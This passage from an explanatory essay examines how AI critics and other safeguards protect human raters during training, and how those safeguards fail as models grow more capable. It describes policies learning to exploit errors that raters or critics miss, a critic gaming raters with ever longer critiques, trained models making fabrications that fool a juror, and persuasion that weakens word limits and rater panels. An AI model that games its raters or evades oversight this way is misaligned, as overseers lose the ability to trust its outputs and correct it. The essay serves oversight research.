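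The harm depends on how the rater responds to the warnings. A rater who investigates each one and judges correctly examines 260 answers in the first case instead of 1,000, and still catches 80 of the 100 errors. A rater who trusts the critic without checking rejects a fifth of the right answers, and one who has grown tired of false alarms may approve the errors anyway. So a useful critic should point to something the rater can check, such as a line in a program or a passage in a source.

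Training adds two more problems. If the critic always misses certain errors, the policy earns more approval by making them, just as it would if a human rater missed them. And if the critic is rewarded for persuading raters, it can exploit them too, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did by writing longer and longer critiques. Developers should therefore reward a critic for correct warnings and penalize it for false alarms.

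A critic that stays fixed while the policy trains may also help. In the Old Bailey experiment, models became worse at recognizing fabrications as they trained. But a fixed version recognized the later fabrications more easily than the earlier ones, even though the later ones were convincing the juror. However, the fixed version's warnings didn't affect the prosecutor's reward. If they had, the fabrications might have become subtler.

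AI help for raters doesn't settle the dispute in the optimists' favor, because a weak critic may miss what a strong policy does, and a strong critic needs oversight too.

### Which safeguards depend on the model's ability

Mathematically, a cap on selection depends less on the model's ability than any other safeguard does. It sets the same limit for weak and strong models on how much more common an exploit can become than in the base policy. But the starting rate can rise with ability, because a more capable base policy may write more convincing errors before any selection for approval. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, choosing among at least 12 replies per turn added about 3 points to the small Llama model's persuasive effect but only 0.6 on average to those of leading models. Most of the leading models' persuasiveness was therefore present before the selection that a cap would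 limit, though the researchers had told these models to persuade, and ordinary answers would probably start from a lower level.

A developer has to measure the rate of exploits again for each new base policy, because a sample of 3,000 answers from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. The experts who check the new sample also have to be able to recognize the new model's errors.

Limits on what the rater sees can hold regardless of the model's ability, but only when they are severe. A model that can only choose from a list of harmless answers can't add a persuasive argument, though it can still choose the wrong answer. A moderate word limit leaves room for persuasion. At about 51 words per reply, the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study still moved opinions by about 10 points, some 70% of its effect without limits. A more capable model might move them further at the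 same length.

Letting raters question the model carries a similar risk. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. Lang and colleagues suggest having raters ask about what they can't see, but a developer who does this has to weigh the extra information against the extra persuasion. Debates also rely on the honest side being able to answer the dishonest side's arguments.

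Splitting a judgment into specific questions helps most when the answers can be checked without relying on the model's own account. If a program compares a quotation with the newspaper's text, a more persuasive model can't change the result. It can still quote selectively, and more capable models are better at choosing which accurate quotations to show. If a person has to decide whether an argument is sound, a more persuasive model has more room to influence the answer, even when the question is narrow.

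Pooling and rotating raters protect best against exploits that fool only some raters, but the persuasion studies suggest that much of models' persuasion works on people in general. Giving a model information about its listener added only 0.4 points on average to its persuasive effect, so hiding raters' identities would remove little of that effect, though it still matters for protecting a vulnerable minority. Cheng and You's trained model also kept its advantage with receiver models it hadn't trained against. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners compared, so a more varied panel would probably include few people on whom the AI had no such advantage.
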